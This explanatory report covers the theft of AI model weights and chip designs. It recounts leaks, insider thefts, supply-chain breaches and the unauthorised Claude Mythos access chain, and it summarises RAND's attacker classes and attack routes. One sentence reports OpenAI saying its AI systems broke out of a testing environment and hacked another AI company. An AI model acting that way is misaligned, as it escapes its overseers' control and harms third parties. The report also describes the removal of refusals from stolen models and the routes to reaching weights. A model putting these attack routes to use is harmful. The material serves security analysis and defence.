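# Espionage against AI developers and chip firms: the theft of model weights and chip designs

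## What can be stolen from AI developers and chip firms, and why states want it

A small number of companies, most of them American, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a similarly small group of firms designs and makes the chips those models run on. Espionage against these companies means stealing their trained models, the methods behind them, their chip designs or their knowledge of how to make the chips. The thief may be an intelligence service, a rival company or an employee with a grudge. After a theft, the owner still has a working copy, may not notice for months, and cannot get the thief's copy back.

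Much of the spying on AI developers and chip firms is ordinary industrial espionage. But an AI developer's most expensive product is unusual because it is a file of numbers, which someone with the right access could copy in an afternoon.

### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights are set by training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, describes this process. In the first stage, pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This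 uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A second stage, post-training, rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. It takes less computing power but a lot of human labour.

Inference is the use of a model after training. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to produce an answer to the user's question, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

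Training a model costs far more than running it, which is called inference. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American non-profit research institute RAND and the starting point for most later work on the subject, collected the public estimates. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. These figures are dated, and Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the gap between training and inference costs remains and is the main reason theft is attractive.

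People in the field call the weights the crown jewels because they are the product of the developer's chips, its collected and cleaned data, and the methods its researchers worked out, including what they learned from failed runs. Whoever has the weights does not need to repeat any of that work. According to RAND, the holder needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of the network into which the weights fit, to use the model. A competent thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

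How big is such a file? OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a similar model with 1.8 trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number:

1.8 × 10¹² weights × 16 bits = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 8 = 3.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 3.6 terabytes

That much data would be hard to send over a network unnoticed, but a person could carry it on a portable drive. A four-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and would fill in about four hours at 250 megabytes a second.

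Some research results are short enough to carry out of a building without a drive. In 2022, Google DeepMind published a finding that can be summarized as "With a fixed budget, train a smaller model on more text," and it changed how developers planned their training runs. As plain text, that sentence takes up 56 bytes, roughly one part in 64 billion of the weights file. A rival would also want the exact proportions, but those add only another line.

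### The targets compared

AI developers and chip firms hold at least six kinds of secrets that a thief might want. Source code and chip files vary so much in size between firms that only a rough order of magnitude is meaningful.

| Target | Rough size | Who needs access | What a thief can do with it | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Terabytes | Many staff use the model; very few need to read the whole file | Run the model at once, retrain it, remove its refusals | Chips for inference; the software around the model; the skill to build its successor |
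| Algorithmic secrets | One sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Anything from a few researchers to much of the engineering staff | Train better or cheaper models, over several generations | Chips, data and engineers to apply them |
| Training data | Terabytes and up (by rumour, over 10 for GPT-4) | Data teams and outside suppliers | Skip the work of collecting and cleaning | Computing power and training methods |
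| Source code | Megabytes to gigabytes | Most engineers, at least in part | Rebuild the training and serving systems; look for security flaws | Weights, data and chips |
| Chip design files | Gigabytes to terabytes | Design teams; in part, software suppliers and the factory | Copy or adapt the chip; study it for weaknesses | A factory able to make it, and the software that programmers use with it |
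| Process recipes | A page for one step, a large archive for hundreds of steps | Process engineers, mostly for their own steps | Cut years of trial and error in a factory | The machines, the materials and practised staff |

The rows of the table overlap. A training method may exist in code, in an internal memo and in a few people's memories. Someone who has a model's weights can also work out part of the method used to train it. A chip design and a process recipe are each worth far less without the other, which is one reason spies target both chip designers and chip factories.

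Algorithmic secrets need the most explaining, because outsiders tend to underrate them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, define them broadly, as any technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of filtering data. Others improve a model after pre-training, or make it cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the answer and the large one only checks it. (This method is public, like every example that anyone outside a company can give.)

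To show what such a secret is worth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a thief who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. This post-training method turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The thief would not have gained a model to run, but every language model they trained from then on would have been more useful, and the advantage would have compounded from one generation to the next. Stolen weights, by comparison, are valuable at first but become more outdated with each new model the developer releases.

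As the last column of the table shows, a training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although they can still sell it to someone who has them. Some recipes lose their value within weeks because another laboratory finds the same trick, while others might stay exclusive for years. These obstacles are small for a state with a serious AI industry of its own but large for a criminal gang, which would probably gain more from stealing weights.

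### Why RAND concentrated on weights

RAND's 2024 study dealt only with weights, and that choice has shaped the discussion since. Part of the reason for it, as noted above, is that weights combine all the costly ingredients and a thief can use them almost immediately. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, called them a "unique culmination" of many expensive prerequisites in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, and said RAND had decided "to at least start" there.

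Weights are also easier to protect than ideas, because a file of several terabytes is easier to watch. Staff use the model constantly but seldom need free access to the full set of weights, so a company can keep the file on a few guarded machines and let people reach it only through interfaces that return answers and never the weights. RAND contrasts this with the architecture, which an engineer can memorise and take away and which a large part of the staff must know, and with training data, much of which comes from public sources or commercial suppliers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the same point more strongly, calling weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation.

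The case for protecting model weights first rests partly on their being the easiest target to secure. That is a sound reason to start with weights but a poor reason to stop there, because attackers can go after whatever is hardest to secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an algorithmic secret's value and how easy it is to protect, and experts at their workshop thought some of the most important secrets could leak through a chat at a party. The researchers also say that certain secrets are, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

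RAND acknowledges other limits to its 2024 study. The study covers only confidentiality, so it leaves out intruders who tamper with a model or shut it down. It also leaves out misuse by paying customers and how to respond after weights are stolen. It excludes open-weight models because anyone can download their weights, so guarding one copy would be pointless. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, adds product plans, customer data and customers' identities to the list of possible targets. An intelligence service might well want to know who uses an American model and what they ask it.

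### The national-security concern

States have long spied on each other's industries, and few people have called it a catastrophe. People who think AI is different give several reasons, some stronger than others.

The most immediate consequence of stealing a model's weights is the loss of safeguards. A company that offers a model online filters dangerous requests and can close the accounts of people who abuse it, but these protections don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's trained tendency to refuse is copied with the weights, but the new owner can train it away. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of reporting by the *Financial Times*, says this loss of safeguards takes the matter beyond corporate and industrial espionage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT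 Reports* (2026) relays the same reporting, in which security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic referred to potentially catastrophic misuse. Neither account specifies what the catastrophe would be.

The obvious reason a state might want a stolen model is to use it for hacking. In August 2026 more than a hundred signatories warned in an open letter that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face AI-enabled attacks, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). A developer can restrict a model that is good at breaking into computers to vetted customers, but a thief has no reason to do so. Georgakopoulos also links the worry to encryption, because models have become much better at the kind of mathematics it relies on.

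Another motive is direct military use. IAPS names China and Russia as the likely adversaries and expects them to try to steal intellectual property and sabotage AI systems on which armed forces, industry or critical infrastructure depend. The same break-in can serve both theft and sabotage.

The argument heard most often in Washington is that theft threatens America's technological lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts it most starkly in the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness. He describes a finished model as "a large file on a computer" and argues that if China can take that file, or the key algorithmic secrets, America will gain nothing from the trillions it invests. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make a related complaint in a joint advisory. They accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models through their answers, a technique called distillation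 that needs no break-in. They say this shortens development, lowers its cost and threatens "U.S. technological leadership".

The loss of safeguards and the loss of a lead are separate worries, and one can want the weights protected because of the first without being concerned about the second. Lost safeguards would matter whoever the thief was, and to people in every country, but only to the extent that the stolen model can do harm that freely available ones cannot. A lost lead matters mainly to the leading country and its allies, and how much it matters depends on how much a theft speeds up a rival, which is an empirical question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write about how to keep such secrets, also call it highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI does society more harm than good.

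### Spies, competitors and leakers

The same file can leave a company for quite different reasons, and the reason affects both what happens next and who finds out.

An intelligence service stealing for its government can spend years on an operation and draw on state resources that no company has, so RAND's scale of attackers ranks such services above criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. An intelligence service also has no product to launch, so if it uses a stolen model for its own hacking or analysis, the victim may never see any evidence of the theft.

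Someone who steals for a competitor, or to start one, eventually wants to sell something, so the theft has a fair chance of surfacing in a product or a lawsuit. This kind of theft is hard to separate from ordinary working life because, as Brundage remarks, people change employers all the time and bring secrets with them. It can also be hard to separate theft by a company from theft by a state. The American agencies say that the six Chinese firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than government direction, and the agencies present even awareness as only likely.

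A leak has no buyer. Someone with access posts the file publicly, out of conviction, mischief or carelessness, and anyone can then download it, including states that would otherwise have to steal it. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day, citing one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leak may do the owner more commercial harm than espionage, because every competitor gains at once.

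Victims often have to guess what kind of thief they are dealing with, and their response can depend on the guess. After a breach in 2023, OpenAI concluded that the intruder had acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government. IAPS reports that the company chose not to notify the authorities for that reason.

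## Known break-ins, leaks and insider thefts at AI developers

The 2023 breach at OpenAI is one of the few publicly known security failures at AI developers. In two others, a company's model weights ended up on the open internet. In other cases, an engineer took documents, or outsiders used a model that its developer had meant to keep from them. No spy or hacker is publicly known to have broken into a leading developer and stolen the weights of its best model, although such a theft might well stay secret.

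The evidence for these cases varies in strength. A jury heard one of them over eleven days, while another rests largely on what an anonymous source told a reporter.

### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the weights, a download shared directly between users' computers. Meta had already given the files to many outsiders, so the leak did not require hacking the company. At two bytes per weight, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

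Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but it could do nothing about the copies on private computers. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it continued to give researchers access. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how it had weighed the risk of a leak. A month later Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak probably did the company little harm.

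In January 2024, an anonymous user leaked a Mistral model by uploading it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name "miqu-1-70b". Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a Mistral model whose weights the company had not released. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that the file was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He described it as an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised (compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits). Mensch did not demand its removal and suggested, apparently half in jest, that the uploader might credit Mistral.

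RAND's hesitation over whether to count this as a second leak of a leading model therefore seems right. Both leaks are well established, since anyone could download the files and check. But they provide little evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that it never gives to outsiders, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't send their best models to customers as files.

### Insider theft

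The theft with the fullest public record was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. A jury found that he stole trade secrets about the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, according to the Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He took no model weights. The stolen secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, the design of its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

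Starting in May 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the files leaving Google's network were not the originals. He continued until April 2023. By the government's count, he moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 105 of the documents held trade secrets.

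In June 2022, during the same period, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer with a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google found out about the theft late in 2023, when it learned that Ding had publicly presented his start-up to investors in China, and it locked him out of its network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was abroad, and had lied to an investigator about the files. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he had downloaded the documents from the cloud to his own computer. The FBI arrested him in California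 in March 2024, on the day the Justice Department unsealed the indictment.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued mainly that the documents were not trade secrets. The law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it, but more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and the defence called the company's system of confidentiality labels incoherent. His lawyers also told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. Google's measures were evidently reasonable enough for the law, but they look like poor protection against a foreign intelligence service, which would have needed to recruit only one of the people with access to get those files.

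#### Was it espionage?

Seven of the fourteen counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, with one count of each type for each category of secret. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government" and called the case the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, but that conviction stood for less than seven months.

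The evidence that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state came from the last months of 2023, but he had finished uploading the files that April. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level of computing power, and prosecutors presented evidence that he meant to work with two entities under state control. At a hearing in June 2026, they argued that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022, and that his download in December 2023 continued the same crime. Judge Vince Chhabria was not convinced by either argument. In his view, the upload had completed the crime, and the government had never asked the jury to treat the later download as a theft.

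On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts but upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to officials. At most, he wrote, Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

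On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The sentence was light, given that the theft counts carried up to ten years each. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Its memorandum, which MLex (2026) summarised, also cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. Miller puts Ding's fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

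The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal on the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme called MiraclePlus that had bought a stake in it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions reflect the department's own judgement and do not change what a court has found. Unless the appeal succeeds, the case establishes that an engineer stole from Google to further his own business, and describing it as proven Chinese state espionage is out of date.

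#### xAI's suit against a former engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. According to the complaint, Li had sold about $7 million of company stock and accepted a job at OpenAI when, on 25 July, he copied confidential files about xAI's model Grok to a personal device. The company alleged that he then renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. It said that it noticed on 11 August, in a review of records from its security software, and that Li admitted taking files at a meeting three days later.

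These are xAI's allegations, including the claim that Li confessed. In early September 2025 a judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li, which protects the plaintiff while the case proceeds but does not decide whether anyone stole anything. xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied any interest in other laboratories' trade secrets and called the suit harassment by Musk. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI because it described what departing employees had done and not any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

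If xAI's account is right, its monitoring took about two and a half weeks, compared with a year and a half for Google's, but was still too late to stop the files from leaving.

### Outside intrusions

The hacker who got into OpenAI in early 2023 reached the company's internal messaging systems and read a forum where employees discussed their latest work. *The New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from these conversations but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Such details are algorithmic secrets, which researchers inevitably discuss with one another. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in. The exact contents of the forum are also not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the stolen information was worth.

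OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not make it public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies out. He later said that his warnings had contributed to his dismissal in 2024, which OpenAI denied.

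More recent intruders have come in through suppliers. LiteLLM is a free software component that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through a single interface, so it often runs where the keys for those models are kept. On 24 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP got malicious code into it indirectly. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the group first exploited a vulnerability in Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that assembles and tests new versions, automatically installed the compromised scanner. This let the attackers add their code to two versions of LiteLLM, which went out through the public library from which Python programmers download components.

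The bad versions were available for about forty minutes and exposed passwords, cloud keys and keys to AI providers' services on the machines that installed them. In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack had reached more than 2,500 organisations, with Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Samsung among those potentially affected. The firm cautioned that it had reconstructed these figures and that they needed independent checking. Companies on the list may have had keys exposed, but their inclusion is not evidence that anyone used those keys to steal a chip design or a model.

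Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give the feedback on which AI developers train their models, holds personal data about its recruits and material from its clients. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a second group, Lapsus$, targeted Mercor and got in through the LiteLLM compromise. It allegedly took about four terabytes of data, slightly more than the weights file of a model the size assumed for GPT-4, though Mercor presumably guarded its data less closely than a developer guards its weights. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and people whose personal information had leaked filed class actions.

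*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes another attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026. In May, the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and distribute another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models each could reach, in order to use them at other people's expense.

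In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

### Unauthorised use: the Claude Mythos case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. It offered the model to more than forty selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. That same day, a handful of members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using the model without authorization. The group collects information about unreleased AI models.

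Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a group had gained unauthorized access to the model, and most later coverage is based on that report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's systems. The group guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models, as The Next Web explained. It knew about Anthropic's past practices partly from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

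The whole chain therefore ran as follows:

1. TeamPCP compromised the Trivy scanner and, through it, LiteLLM.
2. Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise to break into Mercor and take its data.
3. The Discord group learned from that data how Anthropic named and located its models, and guessed where Mythos would be.
4. The member who worked for the contractor had the access needed to open it.

Nothing suggests that these people were working together. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ probably had no interest in Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced at the time of the LiteLLM attack. The first two steps supplied only a hint, and the guess would have been of little use without the contractor's access. Published reports do not explain why an account meant for other work could access Anthropic's most restricted model.

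The group's access is well supported, because it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems. The link to Mercor is less certain, because it depends on Bloomberg's reporting, whose main source asked not to be named, and Anthropic has published no technical account that would confirm it.

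The group used Mythos but is not reported to have taken its weights. Its members could type requests and receive answers, as paying customers do with an ordinary model, while the weights stayed on the provider's computers. The word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is therefore misleading. Anthropic could end this kind of access by closing an account. The members reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, to avoid attracting attention, and had not used Mythos for hacking.

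The incident still exposed a weakness. A few weeks' use of a model like Mythos could be useful to a government that wants to break into computers, even without the weights. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, and that if a random online forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China." Lindner was guessing from experience and offered no evidence. His guess is plausible for use of the model, but it has much less bearing on whether the weights were stolen, because the contractor's account let people ask Mythos questions and has not been reported to give access to the weights file.

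In an earlier lapse, Anthropic left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how journalists at *Fortune* learned that the model existed before the company announced it.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI model's weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this finding because the developers had already given the files to outsiders, and nobody is known to have broken in to get them.

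In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers across the company's products and those of its clients, said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats. These are skilled, well-funded groups, usually working for states, that can stay inside a network for months. Google had, however, seen frequent attempts by private companies and researchers to copy models through their answers. The statement is useful because Google sees a great deal of the world's hacking, but it covers only what Google detected. Because it refers to "direct" attacks, it also might not cover an operation that began with a supplier like Mercor or with a bribed engineer.

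None of the incidents that became public later in 2026 is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The Mythos group got use of a model, and the LiteLLM attackers got keys. The distillation campaigns covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) did not involve taking weights.

How reassuring is that? It depends on how a theft would have come to light, and the known cases give some idea.

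| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chip and supercomputer files | May 2022 to April 2023 | March 2024 | Ding's pitch to investors, then his indictment |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | A newspaper, from people who knew of the breach |
| LLaMA weights | March 2023 | At once | The leaker posted them |
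| Mistral weights | January 2024 | Within days | The leaker posted them |
| xAI's files (alleged) | July 2025 | August 2025 | The company's lawsuit |
| LiteLLM, first attack | March 2026 | The next day; its extent, in August | Security researchers |
| Claude Mythos access | From 7 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | The users showed a reporter |

In most of these cases somebody wanted attention or money. The leakers published their files, the Mythos group gave a demonstration, and Ding had to advertise to raise funds. An intelligence service would do none of these things. The list is therefore a poor sample of all intrusions, because it favours careless and talkative intruders.

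Victims may also be slow to understand what has happened to them. The LiteLLM attack was public knowledge within a day, but for months the affected companies could not work out how exposed they were, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*. CloudSEK pieced together the extent from stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible, evidence that a more careful group would not have left.

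Even a company that knows it has lost something may keep quiet. Publicity can drive away customers and reveal to the intruder what the victim has noticed. Laws that force companies to report breaches mostly cover personal data, or losses large enough to matter to a listed company's shareholders. By the standard OpenAI applied in 2023, a company could also stay silent about the theft of its weights, because they contain no customer list. If an intelligence agency discovers a theft, it may classify the discovery to protect its sources.

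A little arithmetic shows how much the silence is worth. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a thief has taken a certain model's weights, and that such a theft would by now have become public with probability *d*. If nothing has come out, the chance of a theft falls to

0.2 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8]

The 20 per cent and the values of *d* below are invented, but the contrast between the two values is realistic. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would probably be caught. Users recognised Mistral's model from its answers within days, and a large rival product would need staff, customers and many chips. If *d* is 90 per cent for such a thief, the lack of any report lowers the chance that a theft has happened from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. For an intelligence service that secretly runs the model on its own computers, *d* might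 be 10 per cent, and the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

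## How an attacker can reach model weights

The public record does not establish how exposed model weights are, so it is more useful to ask what a capable attacker could do. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is still the fullest public answer. It lists 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government national security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists. They included most routes because they found a real case. They included some newer ones because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, and a few because several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

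The experts then helped to score each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. A 1 means at most a 20 per cent chance of success, a 5 means more than 80 per cent, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. The scores describe one attacker's chances against an average technology company with ordinary commercial security, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. A 5 for a state therefore does not mean that it could probably steal OpenAI's best model.

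### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation, not an organisation, so one intelligence service may run its routine work at OC4 and its most important operation at OC5.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security knowledge, for days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
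| OC2 | One capable person, for weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months; or an insider | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
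| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders and criminal gangs both fall under OC3 because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the measures differ. Linwei Ding would count as an OC3 insider, since he worked at Google and had little need to hack its systems.

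The leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so even low scores can add up. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

### Nine categories of attack

Many break-ins begin with a software flaw or a stolen password. In the category RAND calls running unauthorised code, the attacker exploits a flaw to run a program of their choosing on the victim's computer. The flaw may be a zero-day or an old one. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, even though a patch had been available for more than two years. The second category, compromising credentials, means using someone else's real passwords and keys. Lapsus$, a group that includes teenagers and later targeted Mercor, got into Microsoft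 and Nvidia partly by deceiving employees.

An attacker can also undermine the access control system, meaning the encryption and login checks. For years the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption devices, and had it weaken them. Finding an unguarded copy of the weights is often easier than undermining these controls. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than ten times the size of the weights file assumed for GPT-4, because an access token gave wider permissions than intended. AI developers also have forgotten copies of weights, such as snapshots saved during training or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete.

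AI-specific attacks exploit the new and often fragile software that models run on, or use a model's answers to copy it. Attackers have used flaws in Ray, a software framework that many AI companies use, to reach models and sensitive data and to mine cryptocurrency on the victims' machines.

Attackers can also reach data or networks that are meant to be inaccessible by wiretapping, picking up signals that leak from equipment, or crossing an air gap. The security company ESET counted 17 malware families that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that supposedly isolated classified networks had unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

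Physical access ranges from planting a device to armed break-ins and military takeover. A USB cable that can give an outsider full control of a computer costs $180. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members. Supply chain attacks go through a company the victim relies on. The thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target, for example, first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion, planted job applicants and pressure on the organisation itself. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, took a large number of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

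The table gives the highest score that any route in each category received.

| Category | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
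| Access to isolated data or networks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A top-priority state operation has at least one route scored 5 in every category except access control, where the highest-scoring route gets a 4. Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak defenses in another, because the attacker chooses the route. For example, even perfect encryption doesn't protect the weights if an employee with the key takes a bribe.

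Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting through in each of the nine categories and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one attack works is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent. If the company makes one category completely secure, the figure falls only to 57 per cent. If it halves the risk in all nine, the figure falls to 37 per cent. Real attacks are not independent, and many combine several routes, but a company that spends its whole budget on one defence will still gain little protection.

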